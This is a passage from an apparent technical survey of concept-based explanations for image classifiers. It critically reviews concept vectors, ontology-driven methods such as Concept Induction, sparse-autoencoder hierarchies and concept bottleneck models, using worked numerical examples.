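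Following the subclass links makes the examples more varied but not balanced. The search found 1,818 pictures of fruit and 1,431 of apples. If the fruit set includes all the apple pictures, nearly four fifths of its examples show apples, which may make the "fruit" vector more like an "apple" vector.

### What the identifier fixes

To test robustness, Tětková and colleagues drew ten different sets of negative images and compared the resulting vectors in two vision transformers, data2vec and ViT. For the concepts sport, fruit and motor vehicle, the average cosine similarity was 0.71 to 0.75 in data2vec and 0.62 to 0.67 in ViT. They take this as evidence that the concepts are well defined. But this test, like Kim and colleagues' significance test, cannot detect flaws in the positive images.

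The vectors changed much more when the images came from a different collection. For five concepts, including "cat" and "bicycle", a vector trained on Wikimedia pictures and one trained on Pascal VOC had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.35 in the pretrained data2vec model. Further training on ImageNet's classes raised the similarity to between 0.2 and 0.5. Both ranges are higher than the average of 0.08 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for two other collections, but they also used different networks and concepts.

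The Wikimedia classifiers still recognised the concepts in Pascal VOC pictures fairly well, with 65–85% accuracy in the later layers of pretrained models and 73–97% after the further training. Two classifiers can therefore agree on most pictures without having similar vectors.

TCAV scores depend on the direction of the concept vector, however. Suppose two "cat" vectors are (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.97), which have a cosine similarity of 0.25. If the gradient of a class logit is (0.5, −0.5), the sensitivity is 0.5 with the first vector and −0.36 with the second. Two vectors for the same Wikidata identifier could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the "cat" concept supports the class.

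An identifier therefore only partly fixes the meaning of a concept. It fixes the sense the analyst intends, which keeps pictures of nightclubs out of the set of houses. However, it does not determine which features the pictures share, and the vector measures those features.

### An ontology of tomato diseases

An ontology can also choose which concepts to test. Amara, Samuel and König-Ries, in *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, wrote an OWL ontology of tomato diseases and used it to examine an Inception V3 network. They had trained the network on photographs of tomato leaves with nine diseases and of healthy ones. Their definition of one disease, with ⊔ for "or", is equivalent to:

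BacterialSpot ≡ TomatoBacterialDisease ⊓ ∃hasShape.ShapeOfLeafAbnormality ⊓ ∃hasColor.(Black ⊔ Yellow ⊔ DarkBrown ⊔ LightGreen) ⊓ ∃hasSymptom.BacterialSpotsOnLeaf

A program reads the colours, symptoms and changes of shape from the definition and makes pictures of them. For a colour, it produces plain images in varying shades. For a symptom, it joins four greyscale patches cut from photographs of leaves with the disease. For shape, it keeps only the leaf's outline. Each concept gets 30 pictures, with healthy leaves as the negative set. A developer who knows little about plant diseases therefore doesn't have to collect examples.

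For the mosaic virus, the TCAV scores were 0.97 for "yellow" and 0.90 for "mosaic patches", consistent with the ontology. For spider mite damage, none of the ontology's concepts contributed significantly. Yet the network correctly identified 99% of the test images in this class, and 87% of the images it assigned to the class belonged there. Amara and colleagues suspect that the network relies on some bias in the dataset.

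That is a useful lead, but the problem could also lie in the concept images. A plain brown image differs from a photograph of a healthy leaf in much more than colour, so all the colour vectors may partly measure the absence of a leaf. The symptom patches have a different problem. They count as "target spots" because someone labelled the whole leaf with the disease target spot, so the class label determines which patches serve as examples of the concept, and the ontology only names it.

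The TCAV scores do not test the definition either. The definition requires only one of the four colours, so a low score for "black" would be compatible with it.

### Siblings and parents

Tětková and colleagues used their vectors to test whether networks group concepts as people do. They took all the sub-concepts of sport, fruit and motor vehicle that were at most two levels down in WordNet and had at least 50 pictures. This gave 43 kinds of sport, 39 of fruit and 27 of motor vehicle. They then formed triplets in which exactly two sub-concepts had the same general concept, such as apple, orange and minivan, and chose the pair with the most similar vectors. For each pair, they recorded how often they chose it when it appeared. Random choice would give a third. These are the results for the pretrained models, averaged over all layers:

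| | Fruit | Motor vehicle | Sport | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data2vec: average cosine similarity | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| data2vec: pair chosen | 95% | 92% | 63% | 9% |
| ViT: average cosine similarity | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ViT: pair chosen | 87% | 91% | 55% | 13% |

Each triplet contains one related pair and two unrelated ones, so the low rate for unrelated pairs follows from the high rate for related pairs and is not additional evidence. Tětková and colleagues suggest that sport did worst because it is the broadest of the three concepts.

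The networks clearly represent siblings such as apples and oranges similarly, but that is a much weaker property than representing every apple as a fruit. Any three compact groups of vectors would pass the test, whatever made the vectors in each group similar. Motor vehicles often appear on roads, for example, and the road alone could make their vectors similar. A harder test would include siblings that look different and unrelated concepts that look alike. Bats and whales are both mammals, but a bat in a photograph may look more like a bird.

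Subsumption requires the classifier for a general concept to accept pictures of its sub-concepts. Tětková and colleagues also tested this, running up to 10,000 pictures of each sub-concept through the general concept's classifier. Concept activation regions often put the sub-concepts under the right general concept in later layers, but the results for concept activation vectors varied greatly from one layer to the next. The researchers conclude that these vectors are more stable as directions than as classifiers.

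This could happen if, for example, apples lie at 3 along the "fruit" direction, bananas at 1 and random pictures near 0. A threshold of 0.9 would then accept all the bananas and a threshold of 1.1 would reject them all, although the direction is the same. A region with a curved boundary can enclose the apples and the bananas separately, so it does not need one threshold that suits both.

The hierarchy may also come from the choice of examples. The search for "fruit" follows subclass links, so its positive examples probably include apples. If the region fitted to those examples then includes apples, this is weak evidence of how the network organises fruit. A more informative test would leave all apples out of the "fruit" examples and check whether the region still includes them.

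### Trees built from the network itself

Another approach is to build a hierarchy from the network and then compare it with WordNet. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, start from the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class. They scale these vectors to length 1 and repeatedly merge the closest classes or groups, representing each group by the average of its classes' vectors. To name a group, they look for the most specific WordNet term that covers all its classes, so a group of dogs and cats becomes "mammal".

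They expected such a tree to differ from WordNet's. WordNet places birds closer to cats than to aeroplanes because birds and cats are animals, but birds and aeroplanes both appear against the sky in photographs. Lee and colleagues compare WordNet's tree with the one from ResNet10, a small network trained on ten classes, and say that the network's tree groups classes by how similar their typical backgrounds look.

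This description does not fit the whole tree, since one group consists of frogs, cats and aeroplanes, whose backgrounds have little in common. Wan and colleagues blame ResNet10's lower accuracy, which was 93.6%. A larger network with 97.6% accuracy produced a tree that separated all the animals from all the vehicles. Using a different method, *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) also found that the larger network's hierarchy was closer to WordNet's for birds and frogs. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that not all classifiers produce a tree like ResNet10's.

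The evidence for the role of backgrounds is better. Wan and colleagues tested a tree for the same ten classes on pictures of unfamiliar classes. It sent 88% of seashore pictures to a group they describe as vehicles with a blue context, and then mostly to "ship", although the pictures contained no objects. It also classed 90% of teddy bears as animals, most often as dogs. In another test, the branches for animals and vehicles were 80–95% accurate on new kinds of animal and vehicle. The WordNet names were therefore mostly right, but a reader could not tell from them that the tree could count blue water as evidence of a vehicle.

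Wan and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet18 with a decision tree and trained the network further. Its accuracy on 100 classes was 77.1% with a tree built from the network's own weights and 74.1% with one based on WordNet. This suggests that visual groupings suit a classifier better than zoological ones, though it doesn't show which a person would prefer as an explanation.

Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, use the whole network instead of its last layer. They build a co-activation graph with one node for each unit, including the units that produce the class scores. Two nodes have a link if the activations of their units have a correlation above 0.3 over a set of test images. Standard software turns each node into a vector that reflects its position in the graph, and clustering the vectors gives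 a tree. A WordNet term t then goes to the cluster C that it fits best, according to the score

F(C, t) = 2 · N(C, t) / (N(C) + N(t))

where N(C) is the number of items in the cluster, N(t) is the number of items that fall under the term, and N(C, t) is the number that do both. The method deletes clusters without a term and reads the remaining tree as a list of subclass statements.

Horta and colleagues compared these statements with WordNet in two ways. The direct comparison accepts only links between neighbours in WordNet. It rejects "every German shepherd is a dog", because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between, whereas the transitive comparison accepts it. The table gives the best F-scores for networks trained on ImageNet and for one with random weights:

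| Network | Direct | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152, also trained to predict general groups | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Training clearly moves a network's groups towards WordNet's. But the untrained network already scores 0.22 in the direct comparison, because the method attaches WordNet's terms wherever they fit best, so a score of 0.50 should be compared with 0.22 rather than with zero. Clustering produces nested groups even from random numbers, so the nesting is not evidence of subsumption, and only the match with WordNet's groups can be.

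### Hierarchies among autoencoder features

The features of a sparse autoencoder do not have to form a tree, so any hierarchy among them is more informative. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2 and recorded which ImageNet classes activated each feature. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so for each feature they could look up the most specific WordNet term that covers all these classes. They then calculated its coverage:

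coverage = (number of classes that activate the feature) / (number of ImageNet classes under the term)

In layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. One feature responded to seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that the term they share includes about 59 classes. In layer 36, 90 features that responded to more than one class had a coverage of 1, meaning they exactly matched groups such as whales, warships and woodwind instruments. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, so its training did not specify these groups.

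This is good evidence that a network can develop some of WordNet's categories by itself, but 90 features are less than 1% of the 12,288 in each autoencoder. Some of the groups are also very small, such as whales, which have only two classes in ImageNet. The measure favours kinds of thing over attributes. A feature that responded to exactly tigers and zebras might detect stripes very well, but the most specific WordNet term for both is "placental mammal", which covers so many other classes that the feature's coverage would be close to 0.

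Some autoencoders encourage a hierarchy during training. A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its features in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, matching the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in a collection of species photographs. For each feature, the researchers took the 16 images that activated it most and measured how specific a biological group each pair shared. Features added in the larger groups tended to respond to more specific groups of species.

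That result is about how general the features are, not whether one includes another, so it does not rule out the feature absorption that Grandien and colleagues found.

Placing the features in an ontology is also hard. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares features with the vectors for a list of words and counts a match only if the cosine similarity is above 0.42. About 10% of the features matched a word in one type of autoencoder, and only 1–3% did in two others, including the Matryoshka type. The unmatched features may still be meaningful, but the method cannot assign them a word.

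A description can contradict the hierarchy even when every concept has a name. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, discuss methods that describe an image by writing its activation as a sum of a few concept vectors. These methods usually pick the vector closest in direction to the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this with the remainder. For a cat picture, the remainder can point towards "vehicle", and the method would then add that concept to the description.

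Their alternative uses the differences between concepts and their parents:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

The method of Nguyen and colleagues looks for a sum of concept vectors that follows a single path down the hierarchy, so a description cannot combine "cat" with "vehicle". To find the right path, it needs the vectors for each concept's descendants to lie in a cone around that concept's vector, with no overlap between the cones of siblings. The difference between child and parent must also be perpendicular to the parent. They report that models such as CLIP support these conditions, and that their method identifies concepts more accurately than earlier ones. The search procedure makes each description consistent with the hierarchy, but not necessarily correct. The path from "vehicle" to "car" would be consistent even for a picture of a cat.

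## Describing a trained network in the terms of an ontology

Wan, Horta and their colleagues derived the shape of their trees from the network and used WordNet only for names. Concept Induction gives the ontology a larger role. It takes images that strongly activate one unit of a network and images that do not, and searches an ontology for a class expression that separates the two groups. Other methods train classifiers to detect an ontology's classes in the activations, or use a knowledge graph to record what happens when a concept is removed from an image. Each method can be judged by whether the ontology's definitions add anything to a plain list of words, and whether the resulting description is faithful to what the network computes.

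### How Concept Induction works

A Concept Induction program needs a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples, and an ontology K that includes facts about the examples. It looks for a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P

K ⊭ E(q) for every q in N

The symbol ⊨ means that a statement follows from K, and ⊭ means that it does not. Suppose one positive image shows a zebra and another shows a horse, while the two negative images show a goldfish and a car. If K contains the axioms Zebra ⊑ Equid and Horse ⊑ Equid, the expression ∃shows.Equid meets both conditions. No annotation mentions equids, so a program that only counted the words in the annotations could not find this expression.

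Because of the open-world assumption, a picture can meet the condition for negative examples and still fit the concept. If the annotators missed a horse in the picture of the car, K does not entail that the picture shows an equid, so the program counts the picture as correctly excluded.

Often no expression fits every example, and the program returns approximations. One way to rank them is by coverage:

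coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

Here Z₁ contains the positive examples that E covers, and Z₂ contains the negative examples that it does not cover. In the example above, ∃shows.Equid has a coverage of 4/4 and ∃shows.Zebra has 3/4. Coverage is misleading when one set is much larger than the other. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, an expression that applies to no image has a coverage of 0.99.

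### From a neuron to a label

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used Concept Induction to label the 64 units, or neurons, in a late layer of a ResNet50V2. The network sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "bathroom", "street" and "skyscraper". The photographs came with lists of the objects they show, but the network did not receive these lists. A program linked each object name to the class with exactly the same name in a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

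The researchers ran 1,370 images through the network and recorded each neuron's maximum activation. Images that reached at least 80% of that maximum became the neuron's positive examples, and those that reached at most 20% became its negative examples. A fast heuristic program called ECII then searched for the expression with the highest coverage. A more thorough program, DL-Learner, does not scale to a hierarchy of this size.

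For neuron 1, the best expression was "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994. To check this label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it and downloaded 233 new pictures. Of the 186 they used first, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the pictures they had found for other labels. They required at least 80% to confirm a label. Of the 47 remaining pictures, 91.5% activated the neuron, and the median activation was 4.13, compared with 0 for other pictures.

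Most of the example crosswalk pictures that failed to activate the neuron were computer graphics, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. Several of the non-crosswalk pictures that did activate it showed bushes or other parts of a road. The third-ranked expression for this neuron, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993, almost the same as "cross walk", but only 48.1% of new bush pictures activated the neuron. High coverage on the original images is therefore weak evidence for a label. For another neuron, "flooring, fluorescent tube" had a coverage of 1.000, but only 38.3% of the new pictures activated it.

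In this check, "activate" seems to mean any response above zero. The longer version of the paper defines it as at least 80% of the maximum, but the figures for neuron 8 do not fit that definition. 54.4% of the non-target pictures activate the neuron, but their median activation is only 0.32, compared with 5.34 for target pictures. If more than half of these pictures had reached 80% of the maximum, their median would be far higher. So 88.7% is probably the share of crosswalk pictures to which neuron 1 responded at all, a much lower threshold than the one for the original positive images.

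The rule for confirming a label also does not take into account how the neuron responds to other pictures. The label "central reservation", the strip that divides a road, was confirmed for neuron 43 because 95.5% of pictures of central reservations activated the neuron, but 85.0% of the other pictures did too. The neuron responded more strongly to central reservations, with a median of 8.08 against 3.60, which gives the label some support. But this is a difference in degree, and the rule would have confirmed the label without it.

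### Comparison with other sources of labels

Dalal and colleagues compared their labels with those from CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs no annotations because it uses the model CLIP to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each image. It then gives a neuron the word whose matches best fit the neuron's activations. For the other comparison, Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the object lists of the positive images and of some negative ones, and asked it what distinguished the two groups. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

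| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Distinct labels that also passed a significance test | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| Mean accuracy of CAVs for all proposed concepts | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.876 |

Concept Induction produced the largest number of distinct labels, which Dalal and colleagues regard as an advantage, but GPT-4's labels were confirmed for more neurons. GPT-4 tended to name whole scenes and to reuse labels, with "Street Scene" and "Living Room" each confirmed for several neurons. This repetition is not necessarily a fault, because if five neurons in a scene classifier all respond to streets, giving them the same label is more accurate than giving each a different one.

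For the last row of the table, Dalal and colleagues trained a CAV on the whole layer for each proposed concept, whether or not its label had been confirmed. They found no significant difference between Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect. Vague concepts such as "indoor home setting", whose CAV was only 67% accurate, lowered GPT-4's average.

These accuracies are weak evidence about whether the neurons' labels are correct, because they show only that information about a concept is present somewhere in the layer. Neuron 20 had the label "fire hydrant", but only 5.7% of the hydrant pictures activated it, compared with 13.2% of other pictures. The label was clearly wrong, yet the CAV for "fire hydrant" was 92.5% accurate.

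### What the hierarchy contributes

Only 20 of the 64 neurons received a confirmed label from Concept Induction. Another 14 did not respond to any image, which leaves 30 active neurons whose best label was not confirmed. Some of these may respond to things the annotators did not list, or to several unrelated things. Others may contribute to a pattern across many neurons, which Dalal and colleagues left for later work.

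The labels are logically simple. Of the 50 labels for active neurons, 17 are single class names, such as "road", and 33 are conjunctions of two names, such as "footboard ⊓ chain". None contains "or", "not" or a relation. Taken literally, "footboard ⊓ chain" describes a single object that is both a footboard and a chain, not an image that shows one of each.

The literal reading causes no trouble here because the hierarchy contains only subclass links. In an ontology with the sensible axiom that no footboard is a chain, the literal expression would be an empty class. A different limit is that the label "edifice, skyscraper" is equivalent to "skyscraper" if every skyscraper is an edifice.

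Subclass links could still help, as they did with equids, by grouping images whose annotations name different objects. But most of the labels are specific names, such as "soap dispenser", "night table" and "fire escape", that look like the annotators' own terms. A simple search of the object lists might have found many of them. The comparison does not include such a search, so it does not measure how much the two million classes contributed. The large vocabulary may matter more in a specialised field. Dalal and colleagues suggest medical diagnosis, where a list of common English words would omit many of the relevant terms.

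### A label that fits without being faithful

Dalal and colleagues argue that Concept Induction is inherently explainable because it relies on deduction, while CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 are black boxes. This helps anyone who wants to trace where a label came from, but it does not make the label faithful. The deductions concern the objects in the annotated images, and the link between those objects and the neuron is a correlation.

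Several labels can fit the same neuron about equally well. These are the shares of target and other pictures that activated two of the neurons:

| Neuron | Label from Concept Induction | Target | Other | Label from GPT-4 | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk | 88.7% | 28.9% | Street Scene | 92.1% | 29.9% |
| 8 | shower stall, cistern | 100.0% | 53.2% | Bathroom | 98.8% | 47.9% |

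The two methods use different pictures, so small differences between their results mean little. "Street" and "bathroom" are two of the network's ten classes, and a late layer is likely to contain neurons that respond to them. Neuron 1 might therefore respond to crosswalks only because they appear in streets. One test would be to edit the crosswalk out of a photograph of a street. If the neuron's activation hardly changed, "cross walk" would be the wrong description, even if many crosswalk pictures activate the neuron.

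A correct description of a neuron does not show how the network uses it. To test whether the network uses the neuron to recognise streets, one could set its activation to zero and see whether the logit for "street" falls. A description also cannot include anything that the annotations omit, such as the ink marks around skin lesions.

### Classes computed from pixels

Concept Induction can also work with classes that a program computes directly from an image. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) uses such classes to study classifiers of crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. Earlier work had shown that these networks can often identify an image's class from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, usually taken from the background. On one dataset with two classes, they were right about 91% of the time, compared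 with 50% for guessing. Dalal and colleagues investigated which visual properties of these patches the networks' neurons respond to.

Software measured 338 properties of each patch, such as edge strength and texture coarseness. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class. For example, a patch with a value of 0.1225 for one texture filter belongs to the class for values between 0.105 and 0.150. The smaller ontologies allowed them to use DL-Learner, whose expressions can include relations and negation.

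They examined four types of network at three depths, on five datasets and five patch positions, with 50 neurons from each layer. Each case combined one neuron with one family of properties, which gave 105,000 cases. The search returned an expression in 77,027 of them, and 48,013 of these were suitable for testing on new patches. To pass, an expression had to pick out patches with significantly higher activations and at least a medium effect size, measured by Cliff's delta:

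δ = P(a⁺ > a⁻) − P(a⁺ < a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation for a random patch that fits the expression and a⁻ is the activation for a random patch that does not. The threshold was 0.33, which means that, if there are no ties, the patch that fits has the higher activation about two times out of three.

Of the pairs tested, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The average pass rate was 40.2% in middle layers, 26.9% in somewhat deeper ones and 12.0% in the deepest. This decline would be expected if deep layers respond less to simple textures and more to whole objects, but part of it comes from the study's design. A language model chose which properties to test in which layers, and the two families with the highest pass rates, edges and Gabor filters (which measure directional texture), were tested only in the middle layers. The decline remains but is less steep in a fairer comparison that uses only the Tamura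 features, which measure coarseness, contrast and directionality and were tested at every depth. Their pass rate fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then to 33.6%.

The vocabulary limits what such a search can find. One family, Zernike moments, describes shapes with a set of mathematical functions, and for these the program returned only "Thing", the OWL class that contains everything. "Thing" covers all the positive examples but excludes none of the negative ones, so the program can be expected to return it when no better expression is available.

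Pass rates did not rise with a network's reliance on background. They were highest for a sugarcane dataset with moderate reliance (40.5%) and lowest for a cassava dataset with high reliance (19.2%). A network may therefore depend heavily on background properties that were not measured, or its neurons may respond to background texture that does not affect its classifications. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi acknowledge that their associations do not show which features influence the classification, and propose changing the features in the images to find out.

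These classes have a clear advantage over "cross walk" because membership can be calculated from a patch's pixels, so nobody has to collect or annotate examples. The ontology adds very little, though. Its main axioms state that each interval is a subclass of the property it belongs to, and a program that searched for suitable numerical thresholds could produce much the same rules. The results are also hard to interpret, since few people can picture a texture filter with a value of 0.12.

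### Detecting an ontology's classes in the activations

In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite work in the opposite direction. They start with the classes of an ontology and train a small classifier, called a mapping network, to detect each class from a network's activations. A reasoner then combines the detected classes with the ontology's axioms to derive the network's output. The simplest mapping networks are single-unit linear classifiers, like the one used to compute a CAV, while others have three layers and can learn curved decision boundaries.

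They tested the idea on artificial pictures of trains. Three networks each learned to recognise one type of train, called A, B and C, with an accuracy of about 99%. The ontology defines these types by way of more familiar classes. A passenger car, for example, is a wagon with a circle inside, and a reinforced car has double walls. Two of the axioms are:

∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain

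TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain

Suppose the network for type A accepts a picture, and the mapping networks detect a reinforced car and a passenger car. The first axiom then implies that the train is a war train, and the second implies that it is of type A. The justification consists of these observations and a minimal set of axioms that together imply the output.

The axioms also predict which classes the activations should contain. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expect a network to represent the concepts that are relevant to its task, and they define relevance logically. A concept C₁ is relevant to C₂ under the axioms T if there is a set of simple facts A about some individual x such that:

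- T and A do not entail C₂(x)
- T, A and C₁(x) together entail C₂(x)
- T, A and C₁(x) are consistent

For example, the ontology defines a long freight train as both a long train and a freight train. It also classifies any train with at least two freight wagons as a freight train. If A contains only the fact that x is a long train, it does not follow that x is a long freight train. It does follow if we add that x has two freight wagons, so having two freight wagons is relevant.

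The researchers tried to detect 11 concepts in each of the three networks, using 800 training pictures per concept. Accuracy was generally highest for the relevant concepts. Reinforced cars were easier to detect in the network for type A, where they matter, than in the other two. The researchers could not reliably detect wagons with open roofs, which are irrelevant to all three types, in any network. Mapping networks usually needed fewer labelled pictures than new image classifiers trained to recognise the same concepts, which suggests that the original networks had already extracted much of the information needed to recognise them.

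One exception was long wagons, which were relevant to type B but harder to detect, perhaps because other concepts the network had learned made them redundant. Another was long trains, which were irrelevant to type C but still represented in the network for type C, because most pictures of that type happened to show them.

The definitions are clearly useful here. A list of the same 11 words would give no reason to expect one network and not another to represent reinforced cars, and a reasoner could not derive the output from it. But the experiment strongly favored definitions. Few ontologies describe photographs as completely as this one describes its images, because the researchers designed it for the task and its axioms state exactly how the types depend on the parts.

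De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite recognise that the justifications are not necessarily faithful. They compare them to descriptions of a geometric phenomenon in Cartesian and polar coordinates. The two descriptions differ, and perhaps neither matches how a person understands the phenomenon, but both are meaningful and plausible. They consider such a description to be sufficient in many cases.

The comparison is imperfect because two coordinate systems describe the same points and can be converted into each other, whereas a justification can disagree with the network's computation. The output of any network that identifies type C correctly will usually match a derivation from the definition of type C, however the network computes it. If the network uses train length as evidence for type C, its justifications will omit this, because no axiom connects long trains with type C. Someone who relied on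 the justifications would therefore not expect the network's mistakes on short trains. A plausible justification may be enough for someone who wants to know why a train counts as type C, but not for someone who wants to know why the network classified it that way.

### Removing concepts from the image

A more direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on something is to remove it. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) combine this with an ontology in *OCCAM*. Their method needs no access to a network's activations, only to its outputs. A multimodal model lists concepts it sees in an image, a second model marks the pixels that belong to each, and a third fills in the marked area with plausible background. If f is the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted, the contribution of concept k to the classification of image x is

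s = f(x) − f(x without k)

The method stores each result in a knowledge graph that links classes, images, concepts and experiments. A language model can then query the graph and write a report on a class. For example, it can query the average effect of removing "beak" from all the pictures that the classifier labelled "macaw".

In their example, removing "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" or "macaw" caused the score for "macaw" to drop sharply, while removing "beak" or "eye" had little effect. The report concluded that the classifier relies on high-level categories more than on beaks and eyes. But the method removes a region of the image, and the word attached to that region does not affect the result. The first four terms probably all refer to the same pixels, those of the whole bird. Without the bird, almost any classifier would stop predicting "macaw", whatever property of the bird it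 relied on.

For the same reason, the method suits objects and parts better than attributes. Deleting the region that contains a zebra's stripes and filling it with background also removes the zebra.

In the macaw example, an ontology in which every macaw is a parrot and every parrot is a bird could have helped a program recognise that the large effects are not independent findings. The graph in *OCCAM* does not define concepts such as "macaw" or "beak", or record how concepts relate to one another. Its schema specifies what kinds of record exist and how they may be connected, and the reasoner checks, for example, that each experiment links only to images and concepts. This helps keep data in order, especially when someone merges results from several classifiers.

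Russo and colleagues tested whether the graph improves the reports. They gave a language model the same evidence as ordinary text, as a structured file, or through queries to the graph. Thirty people and four other language models then rated the reports for five classes from 1 to 5:

| | Text | Structured file | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of people's ratings | 4.55 | 4.33 | 4.70 |
| Average over all groups of judges | 4.31 | 4.23 | 4.78 |

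People rated the graph highest, but only 0.15 points above plain text. They compared the reports with a set of images, so their ratings reflect how well a report seemed to fit the images, not whether it described the classifier correctly. The evidence for faithfulness comes from the removals and does not depend on presenting the results as a graph.

### Logical explanations without an ontology

Explanations can have a precise logical form even if their concepts have no definitions. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) develop two kinds in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is sufficient for the network's answer. As long as these concepts remain in the activation, the answer stays the same, whichever others one erases. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose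 erasure can change the answer. A set is minimal if no concept in it is superfluous.

Suppose a network outputs "zebra" as long as the activation contains "striped" and at least one of "hoofed" and "mane". There are two abductive explanations, {striped, hoofed} and {striped, mane}, and two contrastive ones, {striped} and {hoofed, mane}. Every contrastive explanation shares a concept with every abductive one, since otherwise erasing the concepts in the contrastive explanation would leave a sufficient set intact. One of the search algorithms uses this relation to find both kinds together. A TCAV score measures one concept at a time, so it could not show that "hoofed" and "mane" can replace each other.

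The concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, so nobody has to collect images, and a linear function translates between CLIP's activations and those of the network under study. Delzer and Bender describe a repair method that erases a concept by subtracting the activation's component along the concept's vector, but this can change the scores for other concepts. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "striped" and (0.6, 0.8) for "hoofed", and the activation is (2, 1), which scores 2 for both. Subtracting the "striped" component gives (0, 1), and the score for "hoofed" falls to 0.8. One method that Canizales and colleagues use is to look for the smallest change that sets the erased scores to zero and keeps the others fixed. In this example, it gives (0, 2.5), which still scores 2 for "hoofed".

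An exact check of whether a set of concepts is sufficient would have to try every combination of the remaining concepts, and the vocabularies contained 150 to 300. The researchers therefore assume that if the network still gives its original answer with some concepts erased, restoring any of them will not change that answer. They can then check a set by erasing all the other concepts at once and running the rest of the network once. They report experimental support for this assumption, but it is not obviously true in general. For example, if "spotted" counts against "zebra", restoring it could change the answer.

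In one example, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the label "ship", and "forest" alone for "deer". If the vectors represent the concepts they are named after, the network can recognise ships and deer from their surroundings. A single image can have hundreds or thousands of explanations. For satellite images of lakes that a network mistook for pasture, one algorithm found about 10,000 sufficient sets per image on average. To get a usable summary, Canizales and colleagues count how often each explanation occurs across many images with the same correct or incorrect label.

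These explanations are a more direct test of whether the network uses a concept than a neuron's label is, because the network has to produce its answer from the altered activation. They still depend on the concept vectors and on the method of erasure. A "harbour" vector may also respond to water or to ships, and erasure may produce an activation, such as (0, 2.5), that no image would produce.

The logic also treats all the concepts as independent. If the vocabulary includes "zebra" and "equid", the search will cover activations that keep "zebra" and erase "equid", although any image that shows a zebra also shows an equid. With the axiom Zebra ⊑ Equid, a program could skip such combinations, and the results would describe only changes that could occur in a picture.

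## Training a classifier to respect an ontology

Concept Induction and the other methods for describing a trained network do not change it, so the ontology has no influence on what the network learns. Using the axioms during training links the two more closely, for example by penalising a network that calls an animal a zebra but not a mammal. This requires a separate output for each term in the axioms, which concept bottleneck models have.

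### Two stages and a correction

Koh and colleagues developed the general design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), although others had already used it for particular applications. The first stage predicts a score between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and the second predicts the class from these scores alone. If both stages learn together, training minimises

L = L_class + λ · L_concept

The first term penalises wrong classes, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and λ sets their relative weight.

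Suppose the second stage computes the logit for "zebra" as 4 × striped + 3 × hoofed − 5, and a photograph of a zebra gets 0.2 for "striped" and 0.9 for "hoofed". The logit is −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 18% if the classifier only decides between zebra and not zebra. A user who notices the missed stripes can set "striped" to 1, which raises the logit to 1.7 and the probability to 85%. Such corrections are possible because the class depends only on the scores. If the model also had a direct route from the image to the class, a corrected score would change only part of the evidence.

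Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a common way to avoid labelling the concepts by hand, in which a language model generates them and CLIP measures how well each one matches each image. The labels are then only as accurate as CLIP, which may miss what a particular image shows.

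### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the second stage uses information in a concept score beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a model that sorts clothes gives T-shirts a score of 0.02 for "shoes" and pullovers 0.08. Both scores correctly indicate that there are no shoes, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the garments apart. Training the two stages together encourages such differences because they reduce the class loss.

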